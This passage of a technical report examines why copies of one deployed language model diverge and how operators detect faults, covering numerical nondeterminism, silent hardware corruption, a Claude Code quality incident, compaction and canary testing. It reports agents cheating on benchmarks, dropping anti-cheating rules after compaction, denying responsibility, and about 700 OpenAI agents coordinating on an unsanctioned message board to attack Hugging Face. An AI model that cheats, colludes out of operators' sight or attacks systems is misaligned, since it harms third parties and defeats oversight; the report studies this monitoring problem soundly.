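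A fault that produces error messages is much easier to notice. In January 2026, a mismatch in Anthropic's server settings caused the load balancer to distribute requests unevenly and overload some servers. According to Anthropic's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026), the resulting problems lasted about two hours over two incidents. The August 2025 misrouting, which produced plausible but worse answers, went on for a month before the first fix.

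### Ordinary numerical variation

Servers that work correctly also give slightly different results, because computers round numbers. If a computer keeps three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1,000, because 1,004 rounds to 1,000 after each addition. But 1,000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1,010, because 1,008 rounds up. A language model adds long lists of numbers at every step, so servers that add them in different orders get slightly different probabilities for the next token.

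Researchers disagree about why the order changes. Yuan, Li and colleagues, in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (2025), attribute it to thread scheduling, which does not always run a GPU's parallel calculations in the same order. Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), argues that this is largely irrelevant when a model generates text, citing a test in which a GPU repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times and gave results identical to the last bit.

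In He's account, the main cause is batch size. A *kernel*, the program that carries out one operation on the chip, divides its sums differently for small and large batches to keep the whole chip busy. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, which a user can neither see nor control. Gond, Kamath and colleagues give the same explanation in *LLM-42*. If it is right, two servers with the same type of chip and the same software should produce identical outputs whenever they process identical batches. That would fit the earlier finding that different cards of one type did so.

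He tested the effect by asking Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". The answers then diverged further because each new token depends on the preceding text.

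The small differences matter mainly where two or more tokens are about equally likely. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on three types of Nvidia GPU and one Huawei chip. They repeated each test 50 times alongside other prompts and recorded the ten most probable tokens at each step. About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01% over the 50 runs, and only about 1% varied by as much as 5%. Most of the stable probabilities were close to zero, while those between 0.1 and 0.9 varied considerably more.

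The reason lies in *softmax*, the formula that turns the model's raw scores into probabilities. If a token has probability p and its score changes by a small amount d, its probability changes by about

p(1 − p)d.

If rounding error changes a token's raw score by a small amount d, the token's probability changes by about 0.25d when it is at 50% and about 0.01d when it is at 99%. The same error therefore changes the probability about 25 times as much when the choice is evenly balanced. Fu and colleagues confirmed that the raw scores vary by similar amounts whatever the probability.

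The study also found that the variation grows with batch size and is nearly the same size on all four types of chip. It measured how much each chip's results varied between runs, not whether the chips agreed with each other, so two chip types could vary equally around slightly different averages. The tests used only one chip at a time, while a large commercial model runs on many.

Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero in 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two different numbers of GPUs (two or four), and three batch sizes. In one case, the most probable next word was "know" in one configuration (49.75%, against 43.91% for "have") and "have" in another (46.65%, against 46.64% for "know"), so the two outputs differed from that word on.

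The effect was largest in models that write out long chains of reasoning. When a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model ran in bf16, its accuracy on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 configurations. The standard deviation was 1.71 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a non-reasoning model of similar size. With fp32, both fell nearly to zero.

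A standard deviation of nine points is about what chance would produce on a test with 30 problems. The standard-error formula gives at most 9.1 points for 30 independent problems, whatever the pass rate. The configurations behaved roughly as if each had made a new random attempt at the test, and the standard deviation alone gives no reason to think any of them was worse on average. On MATH500, a larger set of mathematics problems, the same DeepSeek model's standard deviation was only 1.04 points.

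Because of this variation, an operator cannot identify a faulty instance by comparing its answers word for word with another's, even at temperature zero. The operator has to compare many answers statistically or remove the variation.

He removed it with *batch-invariant* kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. With such kernels, a mismatch between two copies on the same chip type and software build would suggest a fault or a missed update, and a few probes could reveal it. But the kernels are slower. In He's test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the best deterministic version, which He had not fully optimised. Gond and colleagues object that batch-invariant kernels slow down all requests, even if only some need repeatable answers. They also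 reject the simpler fix of turning off dynamic batching (grouping requests as they arrive), because the server would then handle far fewer requests.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used open-source serving program, built on He's batch-invariant kernels to offer deterministic output. But batch invariance does not make outputs match across different chips or software versions, so a fleet like Anthropic's would still need a separate reference for each.

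### Silent data corruption

A defective chip can make copies behave differently even when their software and batches match. *TrainSDC* (2026) defines *silent data corruption* as a hardware fault producing a wrong result without triggering any error signal. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) notes that these errors also get past error-correcting codes, the extra bits that computers use to detect and repair damaged data.

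Before large language models became common, operators of large data centres knew that some processors miscalculate. Meta noticed frequent cases in 2016 and expanded its search for them in 2018. In one case, a single miscalculation caused a large data-processing job to lose rows of data. Google found that a small fraction of its processors gave wrong results on some rarely used instructions. At Alibaba, a few processors occasionally miscalculated checksums, the numbers that computers use to verify data. Applications then treated sound data as corrupt and repeatedly requested them.

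Meta (2025) puts the current rate at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the random bit flips that engineers used to worry about. It attributes the increase to the density of modern chips. SIGARCH, an association of computer architects, reports the same rate for large cloud fleets and compares it with manufacturers' target for commercial chips of 100 defective parts per million, a tenth of that rate.

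A defect rate of one in a thousand chips matters more when a model needs many chips. In the earlier example, one served copy of DeepSeek used 12 machines with eight chips each. If each of the 96 chips has an independent 0.1% chance of being defective, the chance that at least one is defective is 1 − 0.999⁹⁶, or about 9%. The share of copies that give wrong answers may be lower, because a defective chip may fail only rarely and operators remove the ones they find. But it is unsafe to assume that every copy runs on sound hardware.

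Defective chips are hard to find because they work correctly most of the time. According to Meta, a fault can depend on the data being processed and on the device's voltage, temperature and age, and some devices fail only after months of use. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a GPU fault that occurred only with certain types of data. Engineers could not reproduce it reliably and needed more than eight hours of stress testing, with the machines out of service, to identify the faulty ones.

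The usual synthetic tests fail to detect over 60% of defective devices, according to ByteDance's *SDCs in the Wild* (2026), which examined 23 defective GPUs from a large production cluster. If one device in a thousand is defective, an operator with a perfect test would have to sample about 3,000 devices for a 95% chance of finding a defective one. With a test that detects only 40% of defective devices, the operator would have to sample about 7,500. The study also found that corruption often begins as a chip ages, so a device that passed when it was new needs testing again.

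Meta tests its whole fleet repeatedly. One tool, Fleetscanner, runs during maintenance and takes 45 to 60 days to cover every machine. Another, Ripple, runs tests lasting from milliseconds to seconds alongside normal work and covers the fleet in days. Meta (2022) reported that tests alongside normal work found 70% of the corruptions within 15 days, while maintenance-time testing could take about six months to find the same ones. Only maintenance-time testing could find the remaining 30%. A third tool, Hardware Sentinel, looks for defective processor cores without running tests, by analysing errors in ordinary applications across the fleet. Despite its name, it is not a sentinel in the sense used here. Meta says that it outperforms the test-based methods by 41%.

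Most published figures on silent corruption in AI accelerators concern training. Google's Gemini team estimated that it could affect training every one to two weeks. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* cites six incidents during the 54 days in which Meta trained Llama 3. Meta used 16,384 GPUs for that run, so the observed rate was about one incident per 400 years of GPU time. The true rate may well be higher, because these are only the incidents that someone noticed.

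Corrupted computation is easier to notice in training than in serving. The chips in a training run constantly combine their results, so a single corrupted value from one machine can contaminate the update that all the others receive, as Wan and colleagues explain. The run may then produce values that are not numbers, or its measured error may suddenly rise. A serving fleet computes each answer separately, so a defective chip corrupts some of the answers from its own instance and does not affect the other instances. Corruption during serving is therefore a local fault, in the terms used earlier, and cannot be detected by checking a healthy sentinel.

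Meta warns that corruption during serving can affect thousands of users. Automatic detectors can pick up large deviations, but tracing small ones may take hundreds of engineers, and the affected servers have to stay out of use while they work. One countermeasure is to record the normal range of outputs for each artificial neuron and check live requests for values outside it. Because this takes a lot of computation, Meta suggests checking only a sample of requests.

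## How prompts, product builds and session history set copies apart

In March and April 2026, many programmers found that Claude Code had become worse at its job. The cause was the harness, the software around the model, while the model's weights and the servers running them were working normally. Fortune (2026) reported that several heavy users had cancelled their subscriptions.

### The Claude Code incident of March and April 2026

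Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes made at different times. They affected people who used Claude Code or two related products, Claude Cowork and the Claude Agent SDK, but not developers who called the models directly through Anthropic's API.

| Change | In force | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March–7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
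| Loss of earlier reasoning after an idle hour | 26 March–10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limits in the system prompt | 16–20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

*Reasoning effort* is a setting, sent by Claude Code to the API with each request, that controls how much the model thinks before it answers. Anthropic launched Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February with effort set to high, and some users waited so long for answers that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks but was much faster, so Anthropic made it the default. Users soon complained that the assistant seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added notices explaining how to raise the setting, but most people kept the default, and the company eventually restored the higher one. For a month, two people using the same model and the same build could get work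 of different quality because one of them had changed the effort setting.

The reasoning was lost because of a bug in a change meant to save time. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the session history, so that the model can later check why it made an edit. The server also stores a processed version of the history so that follow-up requests need less processing, but deletes it after a period without requests. When a user returned after more than an hour, the server had to process the whole history again, so Anthropic wanted to shorten it by removing the old reasoning once. The bug made Claude Code keep removing reasoning at every later turn, leaving only the most recent block. In a session with one block of reasoning per turn, the model had one earlier block available at the tenth turn after the break instead of nine. Users reported that the assistant was forgetful, repeated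 itself and chose odd tools. Anthropic believes the bug also made their usage limits run out faster, because the shortened histories no longer matched the stored versions.

The length limits were part of the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that Claude Code puts before the user's own. Anthropic told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to see what each did, and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

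Anthropic does not say how many evaluations it ran or how noisy they were, and one evaluation among many can show a 3% drop by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation when two models drop on the same evaluation. A drop this small is also easy to miss. If it was three points, from 80% to 77%, detecting it would take about 2,900 independent questions for each version of the prompt, based on the formula for comparing two samples.

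Users noticed different problems depending on the date, their settings and their habits. In late March, someone who kept the default effort setting and returned to old sessions had two problems at once. Someone who had chosen high effort and always started new sessions would have had none until 16 April. Anthropic says the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent deterioration. It began investigating in early March but could not at first distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback. Rajesh Jethwa, a software consultant quoted by LeadDev, pointed out that the public explanation came roughly seven weeks after the first change.

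### Why staff use and tests missed the faults

Anthropic's own employees use Claude Code, but many of them ran a version for testing new features instead of the public build. An internal experiment with message queuing made the reasoning bug harder to reproduce. A separate change to the way Claude Code displays reasoning also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public build. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

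The bug also appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A sentinel that opens a new session for every probe would miss it, no matter which server it runs on or how many probes it sends. To reveal the bug, a test would have had to start a task, leave it idle for over an hour, resume it, and continue for several turns on work that depended on the earlier reasoning.

Some users worked mostly in stale sessions, which Anthropic calls a corner case. Willison (2026) had 11 open when he wrote about the incident, and estimated that he spent more time prompting in stale sessions than in recently started ones. An operator who tests only the conditions that seem typical can therefore miss most of what some users do.

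A fresh session could have revealed the other two faults if it ran on the public build with default settings and its questions were sensitive enough to detect them. A sentinel that called the API directly would have missed both, because its requests did not include Claude Code's default effort setting or system prompt.

Two copies of the same build may behave differently. Anthropic's release notes for Claude Code describe a tool for running Windows commands as "progressively rolling out", so two Windows users on one build may have different tools. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that some users found Claude Code handing parts of a job to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected, which they could see only in detailed logs. Another user reported that the length limits were still in the system prompt after Anthropic had announced their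 removal.

Anthropic has promised to have more of its staff use the exact public build and to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes the system prompt. These measures would reduce the differences between what staff test and what customers use. They would help with a fault like the reasoning bug only if the tests also include old sessions.

### An outside audit of 6,852 session files

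Weeks before Anthropic published its account, an outside audit documented a decline in Claude Code. InfoQ attributes the audit to Stella Laurenzo, whom TechRadar's *'Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks'* identifies as an AI director at the chip maker AMD. According to a note in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, a version of the audit posted by benvanik (2026), Claude produced the text from the poster's logs. The audit covers 6,852 session files from four software projects between 30 January and 1 April 2026, with 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of reasoning.

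Claude read 6.6 files for every file it edited until 12 February, but only 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. The typical block of reasoning also shrank, by the audit's estimate, from about 2,200 characters in early February to about 720 by the end of the month.

InfoQ concludes that the reported symptoms closely match Anthropic's three causes, although Anthropic's account does not confirm every claim. The dates match less well, because the number of files read per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the first of the three changes. It was 2.2 in the week after Anthropic lowered the default effort, and between 1.6 and 2.0 once the reasoning bug was also active. The logs end before Anthropic introduced the length limits. Anthropic's account can therefore explain only the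 later and smaller part of the decline.

Other things changed in the same period. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February. The user went from at most three concurrent sessions in February to between five and ten or more in early March, and the number of API requests rose from 1,498 to 119,341. Different work may call for a different amount of reading. The audit also reports that a script that caught Claude stopping early or denying responsibility was triggered 173 times after 8 March and never before. The earlier zero is weak evidence that the behaviour was new, because the user wrote the script in response to it.

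Anthropic's account may have left out another cause. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny on Hacker News, examined five sessions that a user had submitted. Every request was set to high effort, but the model produced no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts. Its answers were correct on turns with deep reasoning. Cherny suspected a feature that lets the model vary how much it reasons on each turn, and suggested switching it off while Anthropic investigated. One user reported a large improvement, but another still got poor results. If Cherny was right, answer quality varied from turn to turn within a session even though the settings stayed the same.

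### Compaction

A model can take in only a limited amount of text, known as its *context window*. When a long session has nearly filled the window, the harness has the model summarise the conversation, then clears the history and continues from the summary, a process called *compaction*. Since models write with some randomness, two copies of the same session could continue from different summaries.

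OpenAI examined compaction in October 2025, after users complained that its coding assistant, Codex, had got worse. The Codex team's report, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), states that performance fell as the number of compactions in a session increased, but gives no figures. The team also found that a growing share of sessions used compaction, which alone can lower a fleet's average performance, just as a shift towards harder questions would.

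OpenAI then changed Codex to avoid summarizing summaries, and added a warning that long conversations and repeated compactions can reduce accuracy. Codex still displayed such a warning when *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) examined it. The paper notes that Codex compacts the same way whichever model it uses, and therefore treats compaction as a problem of agent design.

*CompAct-Bench* (2026) tested an agent on tasks it had reliably solved before its history was compacted to about a tenth of its length. After compaction, the agent solved between 46.0% and 68.5% of them, depending on which model did the compacting.

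In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found much less damage from compaction in newer models. They ran agents in one harness on long programming and research tasks and varied the point at which compaction began from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest setting, the GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run on average. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed across the settings. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, scored 0.38 on reproducing research papers at the lowest setting and about 0.60 when compaction began at 260,000 tokens or later. The study covered only a few tasks, with two runs for each configuration.

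Salle and colleagues argue that such benchmarks fail to show what compaction loses. Each task has a fixed goal and the agent's work remains on disk, so the agent can recover most of what it needs from its own files, but not an instruction that appeared only in the conversation. In one benchmark, the agents had three rules against cheating, such as a ban on using the internet. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the summary prompt included an explicit instruction to keep constraints. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51.

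The same pattern appeared in 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The next summary lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone.

An agent that loses a rule during compaction may not go on to break it. In the benchmark runs, cheating began before the first compaction, so lost rules cannot explain why it started. But a copy that has lost an instruction is no longer working under the conditions its user set, and a sentinel that runs standard benchmarks could keep getting the same scores while this happens. To detect the loss, an operator would have to give an instruction once, at the start of a session, and check after several compactions whether the copy still follows it.

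### Long sessions and lasting memory

A session can change a model's behaviour even without compaction. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, collected 57 real sessions from Claude Code and Codex, which contained 169 compactions. To test a session without disturbing it, they copied its history up to some point, asked the copy an unrelated question and then discarded the copy. As a control, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length and structure. A judge, itself a language model, scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to the usual manner of an AI assistant. The measure of drift was

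average score after filler − average score after the real session.

The control matters because very long inputs can affect a model whatever they contain. In one example, when asked about its favourite programming language, the model chose Python after the real session, but after the filler it said it had no preferences.

Ding and colleagues tested 23 models on one long session, and 17 of them showed a drift of at least 0.30 points. Average drift ranged from −0.15 to 0.83. The drift often appeared by the first point they measured and did not grow steadily afterwards. Compaction did not reliably remove it or make it worse. A sentinel in a fresh session may therefore differ from working copies soon after they start work.

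When the models continued the task they had been working on, the real history made their tool calls more accurate, presumably because it contained useful information. But in ordinary chat without tools, the same history led them to ignore formatting instructions and write longer answers. History from unrelated coding sessions changed their manner about as much, so the shift seems to come from coding work in general. The judge's scores agreed only moderately with those of other judges, but a separate measure based on wording and length showed the same broad shift.

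In nearly all the models tested, inserting one short exchange that reminded the model of its role and showed the expected kind of answer restored its usual manner. An operator who begins each probe with a similar reminder could therefore remove the difference the probe is meant to detect.

Some agents also keep notes about a user between sessions, so even a new session starts with a history. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether remembered traits affect decisions where they don't apply. For instance, an agent that remembers a user's dislike of spending money might choose a cheaper but unsuitable setting for an important job. In 105 constructed scenarios, such memories led eight models to choose worse tool settings at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 for neutral memories. Dabas and colleagues repeatedly refined the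 scenarios as a stress test, so the rates do not measure how often this happens in practice. Still, the results show that two copies with the same weights, build and instructions can act differently because their users differ. A sentinel with an empty memory would not reveal these differences.

There is less evidence about agents that run for very long periods. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, cite a 42% fall in task success that typically set in after 73 interactions. The figure comes from Rath's *Agent Drift* (2026), which simulated 847 workflows. It therefore depends on the simulation's assumptions and does not describe agents in real use, although Marín and Chaudhary call it observed data. *Agent Drift* proposes several mechanisms, including a feedback loop in which an agent's outputs return to it as inputs, so one wordy answer makes further wordy answers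 more likely. If several agents share a memory, one agent's habits can spread to the others in the same way.

### Copies that influence one another

Many agents already pass work to each other. In the audited Claude Code logs for March, 26% of requests came from subagents, which other agents had launched to do research or review code. One agent's error can become part of the next agent's input.

Agents can also influence each other without the operator's knowledge. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a security evaluation. The company had not enabled communication between them, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*. Researchers at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that about 1,200 of the agents still made contact through a shared message board (Wijk, Cotra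 and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Between 8 and 13 July, these agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data.

The agents varied widely. Even if OpenAI launched only 20,000, no more than about 6% of them used the board, and about 58% of those joined the attack. They ran on more than one model. Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter post under the same title, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity and an internal OpenAI model for most of the rest. Some agents also had more influence than others. One sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it.

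The agents' decisions were also not independent. As the attack gathered pace, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board quickly joined it. This figure does not isolate the effect of contact, because the agents that found the board had usually been given an impossible task and so differed from the rest. Wijk and colleagues analysed only agents that used the board, so they could not compare them with similar agents that never found it. Still, hundreds of agents switched to the attack within hours of one another after reading about it on the board, and such timing is unlikely if each had decided separately.

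Contact between agents changes what an average failure rate means. Suppose each of 1,200 agents independently has a 1% chance of misbehaving on a given day. About 12 will misbehave each day, usually between 5 and 19. If the agents influence each other, there could be no misbehaviour on most days and 700 cases on one day in 58. The long-run average is still about 12 a day, but an operator who watches for a few weeks may well see no misbehaviour.

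An isolated sentinel is especially unsuited to detecting behaviour that spreads between agents. If one isolated agent in 20,000 would start such a behaviour, an operator would have to test about 60,000 isolated agents for a 95% chance of seeing it start. If 90% of agents adopt the behaviour once they meet others engaged in it, placing two agents in contact with such a group gives a 99% chance that at least one adopts it. The operator has to know that this contact is possible in order to include it in the test. Greenblatt notes that OpenAI's agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May.

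Randomly sampling agents at work would help, but only at the right time. If 700 agents in a fleet of 20,000 have adopted a behaviour, a random sample of 85 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The same sample taken before the behaviour began to spread would not detect it. The sample size formula also can't be used to decide how often to repeat the check, because that depends on how fast the behaviour spreads. In July, the message board had more than 50 participants within a few hours of its first message.

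## How a canary release is compared with the old version

Each of the three Claude Code faults began with a deliberate change. When an operator plans a change, the old version is still running, so the operator can compare the two versions on the same day and on the same kind of traffic.

### The controlled comparison

A well-designed canary is a controlled experiment. The operator randomly assigns some users to the canary and others to a copy of the old version (the baseline), measures both groups over the same period, and applies a decision rule. Random assignment should make the two groups alike apart from random variation.

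The servers being compared should be alike too. Google and Netflix built Kayenta, an open-source tool that automates the comparison. Kaul and Phillips, in *Introducing Kayenta*, suggest sending a small share of traffic, such as 1%, to the canary and comparing it with a baseline of newly started servers running the old version, typically with three instances of each version. They advise against using long-running production servers as the baseline, because a server can behave differently just after it starts. For example, a new model server has no stored prompts to reuse, so its first answers may be slow whichever version it runs.

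Comparing the canary with last week's figures is simpler but less reliable than comparing it with a baseline, the old version running at the same time. Suppose users send harder questions this week, and the old version's pass rate falls from 80% to 78%. An equally good new version also scores 78%, so it looks two points worse than last week's figure. A new version that is two points better scores 80% and appears to have changed nothing. The baseline receives the same harder questions and scores 78%, so comparing the canary with it correctly shows no difference in the first case and a two-point improvement in the second.

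Running the baseline alongside the canary does not solve every timing problem. Google describes a 30-minute canary judged by its errors per hour, a figure that includes errors from before the canary began. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026), which studies models that operators retrain as their data change, points out that the drift that prompted the retraining may also corrupt the new version. Such a version could do well in the canary and fail once conditions return to normal.

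The operator also has to choose what to measure. Google recommends using no more than about a dozen metrics, ranked by how well they indicate problems that users would notice. Processor use is a poor choice because it can rise without harming users and set off alarms that engineers learn to ignore. According to *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (2026), Meta records each check's precision (the share of its alarms that were justified) and recall (the share of bad releases it caught). These practices don't help detect a fault that no metric covers, such as the excessive flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025.

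*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) applies canaries to agents that propose changes to themselves. It recommends setting the criteria before deployment, with candidates such as task success, tool errors and policy violations. The size and length of the canary would depend on the risk, so a change in wording would need less testing than a change in the agent's permissions.

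### Kayenta's fixed-sample test

The default judge in Kayenta, which is part of the Spinnaker deployment software, uses the *Mann–Whitney U test*. The test pairs every canary value with every baseline value and counts how often the canary's is higher. If the versions are alike, this happens in about half the pairs. According to Spinnaker's documentation, *How canary judgment works*, the judge computes a 98% confidence interval for the difference between the versions. It flags a metric only if the whole interval lies outside a band around zero that extends a quarter of the estimated difference in each direction. The operator can also set a minimum change, such as a 20% increase.

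The judge then scores the canary from 0 to 100, based on the share of metrics that passed. Depending on the operator's thresholds, the canary passes, fails or gets a marginal result. If the operator has marked a metric as critical, a large enough change in that metric alone reduces the score to zero.

With twelve independent metrics and a 2% false-alarm rate for each, a harmless release would have a 22% chance of triggering at least one flag. The tolerance band lowers that chance, and the score limits the effect of a single flag. If one of twelve equally weighted metrics fails, the canary still scores 92.

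A pass means only that the judge found no significant difference. In one of Spinnaker's examples, the canary's response time is 23% higher than the baseline's, above the operator's limit of 20%, but the canary passes because the data are too noisy. A short canary with little traffic is therefore more likely to pass, even if the release is bad.

### Why repeated looks raise the false-alarm rate

The Mann–Whitney test is a *fixed-sample* test, which keeps its stated false-alarm rate only if the operator analyses the data once. However, *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports that developers at Netflix ran Kayenta's tests several times during a canary, hoping to catch faults early.

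Each look at the data adds another chance of a false alarm. Spotify's *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework* describes an analyst who applies a test with a 5% false-alarm rate after the first pair of observations and again after the second. If the two tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 9.75%. It is actually a little over 8%, because the second test reuses the data from the first, but it rises with every further look. An analyst who stops at the first significant result will act on chance fluctuations that would have disappeared by the end of the test.

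Lindon and colleagues simulated 100 canaries in which the two versions were identical. They tested after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 per version, with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. The Mann–Whitney test raised a false alarm in 57 canaries, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, another standard fixed-sample test, in 64. In a similar simulation in *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (Ham, Lindon and colleagues, 2022), a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 10% reached an actual rate of 70% after 500 observations.

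When false alarms are this frequent, a canary system soon loses its value, because engineers investigate releases that have nothing wrong with them and may start to dismiss the alarms. If operators instead wait for a single analysis at the planned end, users keep receiving a faulty version until then. A *sequential test* keeps the same false-alarm rate no matter how often the operator checks the results, so a rollout can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

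### Why the average is too narrow

Earlier sequential tests for canaries compared averages. Lindon and colleagues object that an average can hide the faults that matter most. Their example is PlayDelay, the time between a Netflix user pressing play and the video starting. An extra delay matters more to someone whose connection is already slow than to someone who hardly notices it.

An AI assistant has a similar delay before the first word of its answer. Suppose the old version always takes 500 milliseconds. The new one takes 400 milliseconds for 95% of requests and 2,400 for the other 5%. Both average 500 milliseconds, but the new version takes almost two seconds longer on one request in twenty.

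Lindon and colleagues therefore compare whole distributions. Let F(x) be the share of requests that take at most x milliseconds. The new version's delay is *stochastically less than or equal to* the old version's if

F_new(x) ≥ F_old(x) for every x.

The new version counts as no slower than the old one if, whatever time limit the operator picks, it meets that limit at least as often. It is then at least as good under any scoring in which a longer wait never gets a better score, so engineers can agree on the comparison even if they disagree about how much worse a two-second wait is than a one-second wait.

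In the example, the new version does better at a limit of 450 milliseconds, which it meets 95% of the time and the old version never meets. It does worse at a limit of one second, which it still meets 95% of the time but the old version always meets. Neither version's response time is stochastically less than or equal to the other's, and the test rejects the hypothesis that the new version does at least as well at every limit. The developer then has to decide whether faster responses to most requests justify slower responses to the rest. For metrics with no good or bad direction, such as the length of an answer, the developer can test for any difference between the two distributions.

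### Confidence bands for one analysis

The operator knows only the measured shares, which vary by chance. For n independent observations, the *Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality* limits the chance that the measured curve is more than ε away from the true curve at any point to 2e^(−2nε²). To keep the total error rate for two versions at α, the operator allows each version α/2. Setting the limit equal to α/2 and solving for ε gives the half-width of the band around each curve:

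ε = √(ln(4/α)/(2n)).

At α = 0.05, the half-width of each band is about 0.047 with 1,000 requests per version and 0.015 with 10,000. The test reports a difference when the two bands fail to overlap somewhere, so the measured curves must be more than two half-widths apart, or about 9.4 percentage points with 1,000 requests and 3.0 points with 10,000. In the example of the slow answers, the harmful gap is five points, which the operator would almost certainly miss with 1,000 requests per version and find with 10,000.

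The band is fairly insensitive to rare faults, however. It has the same width everywhere, so with 10,000 requests per version it cannot reveal a fault that affects 1% of answers, no matter how bad those answers are. The earlier test for a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 3% needed only 33 extra failures among 10,000 requests, while the band needs almost 300. The band needs more because it has to allow for a difference at any point on the curve, while the failure test checks one number chosen in advance. An operator who already knows which failure to look for is better off counting it directly.

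### Continuous monitoring

Lindon and colleagues replace the band with a *confidence sequence* so that the experimenter can check the results repeatedly. A confidence sequence is a series of bands that are all correct at once with probability at least 1 − α. The experimenter can collect more data at will and stop under any rule, including one that depends on the results so far. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) sets out the general theory.

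One way to build such a sequence is to divide the permitted error among all possible looks. If the nth look gets 6α/(π²n²), the shares add up to exactly α, even over an infinite number of looks. At α = 0.05, about 3% goes to the first look, 0.8% to the second and less to each later one. Netflix uses a tighter formula by Howard and Ramdas, in which the half-width for a single curve is

0.85 × √([ln ln(en) + 0.8 ln(1612/α)]/n),

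where e is the base of natural logarithms. Each version again gets half of α. At a total α of 0.05, the half-width is 0.089 for 1,000 requests per version and 0.028 for 10,000, almost twice that of the band for one analysis. The next table gives the number of requests per version at which a measured gap is large enough to separate the bands.

| Largest gap between the measured curves | One planned analysis | Continuous monitoring |
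|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 36 | 123 |
| 20 points | 220 | 790 |
| 5 points | 3,500 | 13,000 |
| 1 point | 88,000 | 330,000 |

Continuous monitoring needs three and a half to four times as much data as a single planned analysis to detect the same gap, but the operator does not have to guess the size of the gap beforehand. An operator who plans one analysis to detect a one-point gap has to wait for 88,000 requests per version, even if the release is 50 points worse. With continuous monitoring, the operator can stop that release after about 123.

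The test also needs a way to end when nothing is wrong. Otherwise, a canary comparing two identical versions would probably run forever, since the bands would never separate. Lindon and colleagues ask the developer to set a tolerance, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The test ends with an approval once the confidence sequence shows that the difference is below the tolerance at every point. This approval is stronger evidence than a pass from Kayenta, because noisy data delay it instead of making it easier to get.

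The tolerance also limits how long the canary can last. Once the band around the difference between the two curves is no wider than the tolerance, either it excludes zero somewhere or every value in it is small enough to accept. The band narrows this far by about 52,000 requests per version if the tolerance is five points, but it can take 1.3 million if the tolerance is one point.

### The Netflix case studies

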